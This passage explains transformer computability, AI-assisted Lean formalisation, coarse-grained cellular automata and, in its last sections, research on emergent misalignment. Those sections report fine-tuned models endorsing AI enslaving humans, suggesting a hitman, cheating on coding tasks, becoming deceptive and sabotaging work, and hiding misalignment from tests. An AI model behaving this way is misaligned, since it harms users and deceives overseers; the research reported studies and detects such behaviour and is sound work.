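Some other simple tasks seem to need more layers as the input grows. Suppose a long list of instructions rearranges five objects in a row. A machine with 120 states, one for each possible order, can keep track of the order to the end of the list. Theorists expect that circuits in TC⁰ cannot do this for lists of every length. If they are right, a transformer cannot do it in a single pass either.

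### Written steps as a tape

A language model reads its own output before choosing each new token, so it can write intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, and use them as memory. In the task with five objects, it can write down the new order after every instruction, so no single step is difficult.

Jorge Pérez and colleagues used written steps in 2019 to prove that transformers are Turing-complete. As *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, their transformer produces one output for every step of the Turing machine, and each output records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the movement of its head. The text becomes a log of the run. Nothing in a log changes once it is there, so the network has to work out what is on the tape now:

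1. It uses the recorded moves to calculate which square the head is on.
2. It finds the last time the head was on that square.
3. It looks up what the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there before, it looks at the original input.

The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits, because the network has to distinguish step t from step t + 1 however large t becomes. It also uses hard attention, in which each position takes input only from the positions with the highest score.

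Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes. For an input of n tokens, writing a number of steps proportional to log n adds little power. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can do anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the task with five objects. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The proofs assume slight changes to the standard transformer design, for example in how the network normalises its numbers.

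More recent proofs come closer to real networks. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) replaces hard attention with the softmax attention that language models use. To be Turing-complete for all inputs, its construction needs information about how far apart two tokens are. Without that information, the construction is Turing-complete only for restricted kinds of input, such as strings that repeat a single symbol.

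Softmax gives every position some weight, so attention always picks up a little information from the wrong positions. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) uses rounding to remove it. If the network keeps four decimal places and the right position's score is at least 10 higher than any other, each other position's weight is at most e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045) times the right one's. That rounds to zero, so the network reads only the right position.

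The need for unlimited digits has also almost disappeared. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers*, the number of bits the attention weights need grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For 10¹⁸ steps, the double logarithm (base 2) is about 6.

### A universal machine in a prompt

These proofs describe weights that somebody could choose, not the weights of any language model in use. In 2024, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues tested an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, an old model of computation that reads the first few symbols of a string, adds symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. They then wrote a prompt that made Gemini apply all 2,027 rules correctly when it always output its most likely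 token. Running Gemini repeatedly with this prompt could in principle calculate anything a computer can.

Gemini does only what a table with 2,027 lines could do. A loop outside the model shows it the right few symbols at each step and stores a string of unlimited length. Very simple devices become universal if they can use unlimited memory, so universality does not distinguish a good language model from a table. A universal machine also needs a program, so this one would compute parity only if somebody included a program for parity in the string.

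The proofs are still useful against claims that something is impossible. For example, the number of layers in a language model limits what it can compute in a single pass, but a model that writes down its steps can carry out an algorithm with more steps than it has layers. Any real model also has a limited context window, the stretch of text it can read at once, so it can go through only finitely many states. This alone doesn't rule out running algorithms, because laptops also have finitely many states and can run them.

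### 20,000 networks and 15 tasks

Experiments on what networks learn must distinguish learning a rule from memorising examples. Mikolov and colleagues described how a badly designed experiment can confuse the two. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot store and repeat strings of every length, but if the test strings overlap with the training strings, it may seem to have learned repetition when it has only stored a table of examples. Testing a network on longer inputs than it saw in training makes it much harder to mistake memorisation for learning the rule.

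Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind did this on a large scale in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* in 2022. The hierarchy, introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky, ranks tasks by the memory they require. The easiest tasks need only a fixed number of states, harder ones need a stack, where a machine can access only the top item, and the hardest need a tape. The team trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols.

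Besides transformers, they trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed number of values forward from each symbol to the next. They also gave some of these networks a tape. The table shows the average accuracy of the best network of each kind on four of the tasks.

| Task | Memory required | Recurrent network | Transformer | Recurrent network with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
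| Parity | fixed number of states | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | stack | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Write a string twice | tape | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| Sort symbols | tape | 28% | 92% | 71% |

The hierarchy predicted the results well for recurrent networks. The networks learned parity perfectly and failed on tasks that require a stack or a tape, as expected with only a fixed amount of memory. Adding a tape helped them reverse and repeat strings, but they still did badly on some tasks that a machine with a tape can do, such as multiplying binary numbers. In these experiments, a proof that a network lacked the necessary memory predicted failure more reliably than a proof that it had enough predicted success.

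The hierarchy did not predict how well transformers performed. They did little better than guessing on parity, one of the easiest tasks in the ranking, but did well at sorting, one of the hardest. The sorting task used only a few different symbols, so a network can solve it by counting how often each one occurs. Attention is good at this because it averages over the whole input.

### Why training misses parity

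Transformers can also compute parity. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak chose the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it gives the correct parity for strings of any length. Roughly, it uses attention to calculate the share of bits that are ones, uses that share to find the position whose number equals the count of ones, and checks whether that position is odd or even.

Parity is hard to learn partly because an almost correct solution can do no better than guessing. A network that computes the parity of every bit except one is right only half the time on random strings. When the task is to say whether most of the bits are ones, leaving out one bit hardly affects accuracy. Training can therefore improve a network gradually on the majority task, but on parity it provides little information about which small changes would help.

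Another part of the explanation is that attention works with averages. Changing one bit in a string of 10 changes the share of ones by 0.1. In a string of 1,000 bits, it changes the share by only 0.001, but the output still has to switch between 0 and 1. The network therefore has to magnify the difference more as the string gets longer. In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that transformers whose output is this sensitive to every part of the input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. A small change to the weights usually ruins the computation, so training, which moves in small steps, tends towards less sensitive functions.

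A recurrent network can learn parity more easily because it only needs to learn that a 1 switches its state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Very short strings are enough to teach it this, and it then repeats the same step for a string of any length. Both kinds of network can express parity, but only the recurrent architecture makes the rule easy to find.

The problem persists. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compares majority, counting and parity tasks, all with a limit k that ranged from 2 to 64. In a test of generalisation to longer strings, the networks were right at least 96.8% of the time on the majority tasks and did similarly well on the counting tasks, but they did not generalise on parity.

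This pattern fits a proposal about what transformers learn easily. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. A transformer that learns a task on short inputs usually also does it on longer ones if a C-RASP program exists for the task, and usually fails on them if none exists. Majority has such a program, but parity doesn't. Although C-RASP is a weak language, it predicts the behaviour of trained transformers much better than Turing-completeness does.

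### Steps that work on longer inputs

Writing intermediate steps can make parity learnable, but the format of the steps matters. In a natural format, the network would write one entry per bit, giving the parity of the string up to that bit. To write the fifth entry, it would have to find the fifth bit, and transformers often fail to find things by position when the text is longer than in training.

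Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, designed a format that avoids this. For 1011, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd". It starts with "even", alternates between the two words, and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the string. The last word is the answer. Each word depends only on the previous word and a comparison of two counts, so the positions of the ones don't matter.

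With this format, small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 tokens, still computed parity well at 60 tokens, the longest length tested. With a plainer format they failed, although the layout and training procedure were the same.

Kraus and colleagues also proved that written steps help less than the Turing-completeness results suggest. They assumed an idealised learner, a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding each token's position. Under these assumptions, a transformer can be expected to generalise to much longer inputs only if the task is in TC⁰, even when it writes down its steps. Written steps allow a transformer to express far more than TC⁰, but it may not learn to use this extra power from short examples. Jiang and colleagues' transformers avoid the limit by using special position information, which language models do not yet use.

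Another way to avoid it is to let the vocabulary grow with the input. Each square of the tape gets its own label, or signpost, so the network can refer to it by name instead of by position. The network also logs changes as well as values. If the log for square c has three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the network can compare these counts to work out that the square now holds a 1, without finding the latest entry. With both devices, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, and the log is only a constant factor longer than the machine's run. This theorem is again about the idealised learner, and Kraus and colleagues leave open how ordinary training could reliably achieve the same result.

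In the experiments, signposts helped small transformers with the five objects up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. Signposts also improved the answers of three open language models, without new training, when examples in the prompt used numbers as labels. Those models are well behind current ones, but the experiments compare two ways of writing the same steps for the same model. The two formats are equivalent in computability, so equivalence gives no reason to prefer either.

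A language model that can run programs can avoid most of the difficulty of computing parity. It can write a line of Python that adds up the bits and takes the remainder after dividing by 2, and the same line works for ten bits or ten million. The program can read the string directly if it is in a file, but the model may make mistakes if it has to copy a long string into the program, since transformers also have trouble copying longer inputs.

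Mikolov and colleagues had made a similar point about people, that it doesn't matter whether a person can run any algorithm unaided as long as they can with pencil and paper. What a model can learn alone then differs from what it can learn with its tools, and a proof about one need not apply to the other.

### Mathematics in Lean

Formal proof was powerful in principle long before it was widely used. Logicians have known for about a century that one can write nearly all of mathematics in a formal language and check every step by fixed rules, but the work was so laborious that few mathematicians tried. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. In 2026, AI systems made formalisation routine, mostly using a program called Lean.

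Lean uses a type theory rather than predicate logic. Every object has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't try to multiply a number by a name.

Other programs use other foundations. The history of the field in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) includes Mizar, which uses set theory, and Isabelle, which uses a simpler type theory. Mathematicians could write most ordinary mathematics in any of them, so the choice depends largely on convenience. In set theory, for example, numbers are usually sets, so "3 is an element of 5" is meaningful and happens to be true. In type theory it is an error, which the program can report at once.

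Type theory also makes some calculations shorter. In predicate logic, most of the proof for the parity machine was about squares that stayed the same. In Lean, one can define parity as a small program. The proof that the parity of 1011 is 1 is then the single word "rfl", which tells Lean to compute both sides of the equation and check that they are the same.

Set theory is still useful here. Some of the programs that check Lean proofs have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Being able to translate between formalisms therefore lets mathematicians work in Lean's more convenient language and rely on set theory for assurance, without rewriting their theorems as statements about sets.

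### Searching in words and checking in Lean

Drew McDermott's complaint that few interesting inferences are deductions applies to mathematics too, because mathematicians find proofs by guessing, drawing analogies and trying examples. But a finished proof is a deduction. Current AI systems use language models to search for proofs and Lean to check them. Unlike Cyc's general theorem prover, Lean never has to find a proof by itself.

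The work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is an example. The problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that it can, in both a written and a Lean version. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted in a blog post of the same title by Willison (2026), the agents (language models that work on their own for long periods) found the proof after about 88 hours. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

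Cook estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper, nearly 8,000 times as long. His estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page. It also compares people's working hours with elapsed time, during which many copies of a model can work at once. Even if his ratio was 100 times too high, people would still have needed nearly 80 times as long.

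The mathematician Scott Armstrong formalises his own papers using one model that directs up to 12 others, as he describes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026). The directing model first draws a map of the proof, with an arrow from each statement to those that depend on it. The agents then write the most important statements in Lean and freeze them, so that no agent can later replace a difficult theorem with an easier one that Lean would also accept. Cheap models write most of the proofs and get about 80% right, and stronger models correct the rest.

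Ordinary language remains useful even inside a formal project. When the AI company Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, its agents kept a description in words of every statement next to the Lean version. The agents searched these descriptions to find and reuse results they had already proved, although Lean checked only the code.

### How much longer formal proofs are

Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared several formal proofs with the texts they came from. He compressed the files to reduce the effect of different notations and found that the formal versions were about four times as long. People had written those formal proofs carefully, and proofs by AI systems can be much longer, though the ratio depends heavily on what one compares.

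Fermat's Last Theorem shows the problem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof has 129 pages, while the formal proof in Lean has about 13 million lines by Anthropic's count, or 10.5 million without automatically generated code. Neither count includes Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. But as Bailey (2026) points out in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Wiles relied on many results that others had published. The Lean version has to prove all of these unless Mathlib already contains them.

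The opposite happens with the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026 and released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an unpublished version in words has about 60,000 pages.

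| Result | Version in words | Version in Lean | Lines of Lean per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's paper with Vlad Vicol | 145 pages | 270,000 lines | about 1,900 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines | about 100,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 60,000 pages | 17 million lines | about 280 |

Armstrong's paper probably provides the fairest of these comparisons. If a printed page has about 40 lines, the 270,000-line Lean version is nearly 50 times as long as the 145-page paper, although some of its lines may prove background results that the paper only cites. The Lean version is far worse as a description for a human reader, but Lean can check every line of it, while people can easily miss a mistake in the paper.

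The proof's length also depends on how hard anyone tries to shorten it. Alpöge admitted that most of his proof was probably unnecessary, and a shorter version appeared within a week.

### What Lean cannot check

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but somebody has to check that the theorem says what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a careless version in Lean states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

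A false statement like this does little harm, since nobody can prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

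The check was thorough for the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reported that experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines, because the statement is short and uses definitions that people had checked.

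Other theorems need much longer definitions. Xena mentions a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's 26 exceptional groups.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. Lean checks only the formal version, so the written one could still contain a mistake even though the theorem is true. The paper also proves that no program, not even a machine that could solve the halting problem, can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose correctly in every case. As with Turing's result about provability, individual cases can still be easy. But the result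 limits the equivalence argument. A program can translate between Turing machine rules and predicate logic without any risk of misunderstanding because both have exact meanings, which an English sentence may lack.

A correct proof may also explain very little. Three days after the release, Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. By then, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had begun a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page draft that derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen simpler statements. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen, and it refers readers back to the Lean code for some of what it needs.

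## Which level best predicts what a system will do?

A simpler description of a system can be more useful for predicting its behaviour than the most detailed one, even though the system's future follows from its smallest parts. Working out a prediction from those parts can take longer than waiting to see what happens, and the simpler description may predict everything that someone wants to know. This is easiest to check in systems whose lowest-level rules are completely known.

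### Larger cells with simpler rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. Some quickly settle into a simple pattern, others look random, and rule 110 is Turing-complete.

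Wolfram suggested that many complex systems are computationally irreducible. To find out what such a system will do after a million steps, one has to run it for a million steps or do an equally long calculation. If nature is full of these systems, physicists might seem to have little hope of predicting it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that people rarely need every detail. They searched for simpler rules that would predict only the large-scale behaviour of each automaton, as follows:

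1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a way to summarise each block as one large cell. For example, the large cell could be 1 if every cell in the block is 1, and 0 otherwise.
3. Take every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps, and summarise the middle block.
4. If arrangements with the same three summaries always lead to the same result, these results form a rule for the large cells. If they don't, try another summary or another block size.

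When this works, the large-scale rule is exact. Let f be the original rule, g the rule for large cells and P the summary. For every starting row a,

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a))

Running the original rule for N steps and then summarising the row gives the same result as summarising the row first and then running the new rule for one step.

Parity provides a good example. Under rule 150, a cell's new value is the parity of the three old values. After two steps, its value is

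aₙ(t + 2) = aₙ₋₂(t) + aₙ(t) + aₙ₊₂(t) (mod 2)

because the cells next to it each enter the sum twice and cancel out. Suppose we summarise each pair of cells by its parity. Adding up the formula for both cells in a pair shows that the pair's parity after two steps is the parity of three old summaries, its own and those of the pairs on either side. The large cells therefore follow rule 150 too.

For example, the pairs 10, 11 and 01 have parities 1, 0 and 1, so the middle pair should have parity 0 two steps later. It becomes 00, which does have parity 0. If the middle pair starts as 00 instead of 11, it becomes 11, which also has parity 0. In both cases we can predict the parity from the summary, but not which of the two pairs we will see.

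Israeli and Goldenfeld found large-scale rules for 240 of the 256 automata. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants that swap left with right or 0 with 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether these rules have no simpler large-scale version or their search was too small to find one. The number of useful ways to summarise a block of cells as 0 or 1 grows from 65,534 for four cells to more than four billion for five.

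### What the larger cells leave out

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If a large cell is 1 only when all three cells in its block are 1, the large cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both neighbours are 1. Long runs of ones therefore shrink from both ends until they disappear. The large-scale rule predicts this shrinkage exactly but does not predict smaller patterns.

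The missing detail can still have large effects. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, shows that changing a few cells within a block can start a disturbance that spreads along the row without limit. The summary stays correct because these changes never affect whether a block contains only ones. In other cases, the missing detail soon stops affecting even the original automaton. Under rule 110, for example, one can treat two of the 64 possible patterns of a six-cell block as the same without affecting the long-term behaviour.

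Rule 110 also has a much simpler large-scale version. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it. If each large cell is 1 only when its block of five cells is 01010, every large cell becomes 0 after one large step and stays 0. This feature of a Turing-complete system can therefore be predicted forever, but it is of little interest.

Israeli and Goldenfeld got a more useful result from a Turing-complete automaton designed by Albert and Culik, in which each cell has 14 possible values. One summary of it has four kinds of large cell, each of which keeps its value forever. This summary shows where three kinds of lasting structure are, but not the more complicated activity around them. Albert and Culik had left some entries in the rule table open, and the result depends partly on Israeli and Goldenfeld's choice to have those entries leave the cell unchanged.

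Rule 184 shows how a summary can keep what people care about. A 1 can represent a car on a one-lane road, and each car moves right whenever the next space is empty. If we record only the number of cars in each pair of spaces, we can predict where traffic jams will be, but not the exact position of every car.

Several summaries often worked for the same automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the choice of a large-scale description is partly objective and partly subjective. The automaton's rule determines which summaries work, and people choose among them according to their interests.

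### When a level is closed

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, developed a more general test, which also applies to systems that involve chance. Let X be a detailed record of a system and Z a summary of it. The summary is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A level is closed, then, if someone who knows only its past can predict its future as well as someone who knows every detail below it.

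Suppose the cells of rule 150 form a ring. Each cell contributes to three new cells, its own successor and those of its two neighbours. Three is odd, so the parity of the ring never changes. Someone who knows the parity now knows it for every later step, and looking at the individual cells would not help.

The number of ones is harder to predict. The rings 110000 and 100100 both contain two ones, but after one step the first still has two and the second has six. Someone who sees the cells can predict the next number, but the present number alone isn't enough.

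A level of description can be closed even if it only lets us predict probabilities. Suppose a box with two connected halves holds 40 gas molecules, and at each step one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other half. If 30 molecules are on the left, the next count on the left has a 75% chance of being 29 and a 25% chance of being 31. Knowing exactly which molecules are on the left would not improve this prediction.

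Rosas and colleagues define two other kinds of closure. A level is causally closed if one can influence its future as much as possible by acting on that level, without checking the details below. For example, a programmer can change what a program calculates without knowing what individual electrons are doing. They define computational closure using the smallest machine that predicts a process as well as possible. This machine treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for the future. A level is computationally closed if merging states of the detailed process's machine produces the level's own machine.

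They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent and that, for summaries of the system's present state, both imply computational closure. The reverse is not always true. Their causal results assume that X includes everything relevant. If it doesn't, the test shows only which description gives the best predictions from the available data.

A closed level can be useless, as with the description "there is a ring of cells", which is perfectly closed because it is always true. The chess level of Dennett's chess computer is useful even though it is not closed, since stray cells can wreck the computer without anything in the chess position indicating that this will happen. The review article *Emergence* (2025) also questions how these kinds of closure relate to emergence in the sense of something new appearing at a higher level.

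### Removing transistors from a chip

In these examples, the researchers could try many summaries and check each one exactly. Neuroscientists have neither a complete list of the brain's parts nor an agreed higher-level description of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested some neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, for which we have both.

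"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected. The simulation was accurate enough to start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

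Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One or two games failed to start | 385 |
| No game started | 1,560 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but none of them does anything specific to that game. Transistors form small circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two bits, and programs use these circuits in different combinations. A game may start without a certain transistor just because its opening instructions never use that transistor's circuit. A list of the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed would therefore probably not help predict which faults would stop a fourth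 game.

Other methods found patterns that revealed little about how the chip works. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. One analysis correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the processor is working on, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

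The simulation itself predicts the chip's behaviour perfectly, including the effect of every fault. But it doesn't provide the description that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a circuit that adds or compares them. With this description, someone can work out what the chip will do with a new program without following thousands of transistors.

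Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a processor. They also think the lesion experiment would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition, instead of starting a whole game. Damaging a system can help someone distinguish between two algorithms they already have in mind, as it did with the parity programs, but it helps much less when they don't know which operations to look for.

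### Insecure code and harmful answers

Unlike the chip, a language model has no textbook description of its higher levels to compare with what researchers find inside it. An experiment from 2025 lets us compare several candidate descriptions.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

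Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) called this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, and the original model never did. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was almost absent in weaker models.

They also trained models on three other sets of examples. In the first, the code was secure. In the second, the model complied with openly harmful requests. The third had the same insecure code as the main experiment, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the reason for writing the code had changed.

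### What each description predicted

Describing fine-tuning as a change in token probabilities is accurate, but it doesn't tell us which other probabilities will change. Someone who considered only the code would expect the teaching examples to have the same effect as the others. If they also considered the requests, they would know that the two sets differ, but not whether the difference will affect an answer about a marriage. Calculating the effect exactly would require doing all the arithmetic of the training, which amounts to running the experiment.

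In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a language model in terms of its persona, the character that its output presents. As the model learns to predict text from books and the internet, it learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks et al. predict the effect of a new training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request.

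Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a stranger's code is probably incompetent or unethical, and may well be malicious. Training on such code should therefore make the Assistant more malicious in general. But a helpful assistant would also write flawed code if a teacher asked for it.

Suppose a malicious character would insert a flaw in a program half the time and a helpful one only 1% of the time. One flawed program then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious rather than helpful by 50. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would almost always include it, so the program is little evidence of which one wrote it.

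The persona account predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. If the account is taken literally, a few unrequested flaws should leave almost no doubt that the character is malicious, yet after training on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. A malicious character might often behave normally, but the account doesn't predict how often.

Marks and colleagues published this explanation a year after the experiment, although they point out that others had described language models as simulating characters since 2022. Researchers could have used that idea to predict the result, but Betley and colleagues report that their findings surprised even people in the field. Having the right level of description available was therefore not enough to make people expect the result.

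The account also fits a stranger result. When researchers trained a model to use outdated bird names, it began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the 19th century. A person who uses those names probably lived at that time, although the names themselves imply nothing about the number of states.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite the training instructions to ask for the unwanted behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a test of this in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became deceptive and tried to sabotage other work. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. This is better evidence for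 the persona level than explaining a known result would be, because developers used the persona-level description to decide what to change.

### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The one they used on GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

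They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers. To interpret the ten features with the strongest effects, they read the texts that activated each one most.

The most powerful feature was active mainly on the words of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features were related to sarcasm. After training that rewarded insecure code, some reasoning models wrote in their intermediate steps about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

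The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that the feature became noticeably more active once 5% were bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

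These are real predictions from inside the network, but the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. A different kind of misbehaviour might increase the activation of some other feature among the 2.1 million, and nobody would know in advance which one to watch. Wang and colleagues repeated the first part of the search without examples of misaligned behaviour, and the most important features were still among the top 100. They did not test whether someone could then pick out the dangerous features without knowing what to look for.

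The features also showed that "malicious persona" is too simple a description. Increasing the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual mistakes, while increasing one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual mistakes. Training on obviously bad advice produced more absurd answers than training on subtly bad advice, and activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more strongly.

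Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported similar results for four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). When they increased a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched human-written text for the source of these features. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did. On the persona account, this may be because a cruel answer from the Assistant is evidence that the Assistant is cruel, while a story about a cruel person is not.

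### Where the persona level fails

If fine-tuning simply made the Assistant malicious, we might expect the model to describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. They asked each model 350 questions ten times and recorded the most harmful answer to each. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more.

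| Subject of the bad examples | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, medicine and extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Three of the models behaved like a single malicious character who admits to being one. The other three gave harmful answers but always identified with the aligned AI. In another test, each model saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and had to pick the one it was more likely to give. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

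On the persona account, these three models could be presenting a malicious character who lies. But a malicious character could either admit its malice or deny it, so we can't predict from the persona which it will do. An early analysis by Weckauff and colleagues suggests a different explanation, based on the network's internal features. The directions in the network that represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so training can change one without changing the other much.

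The persona level also doesn't predict which models will be affected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o, whose deception score rose by 23.1 percentage points. But it also cites an earlier finding of no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Someone who asks what sort of person writes such code would make the same prediction for both models.

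The wording of a question can also affect a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked the model to format its replies as Python programs, which resembled its training examples. A person who wants to harm others would not normally become more open about it when writing in Python. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves in certain contexts, such as programming. A prediction based on its persona in ordinary conversation would then be wrong in those contexts.

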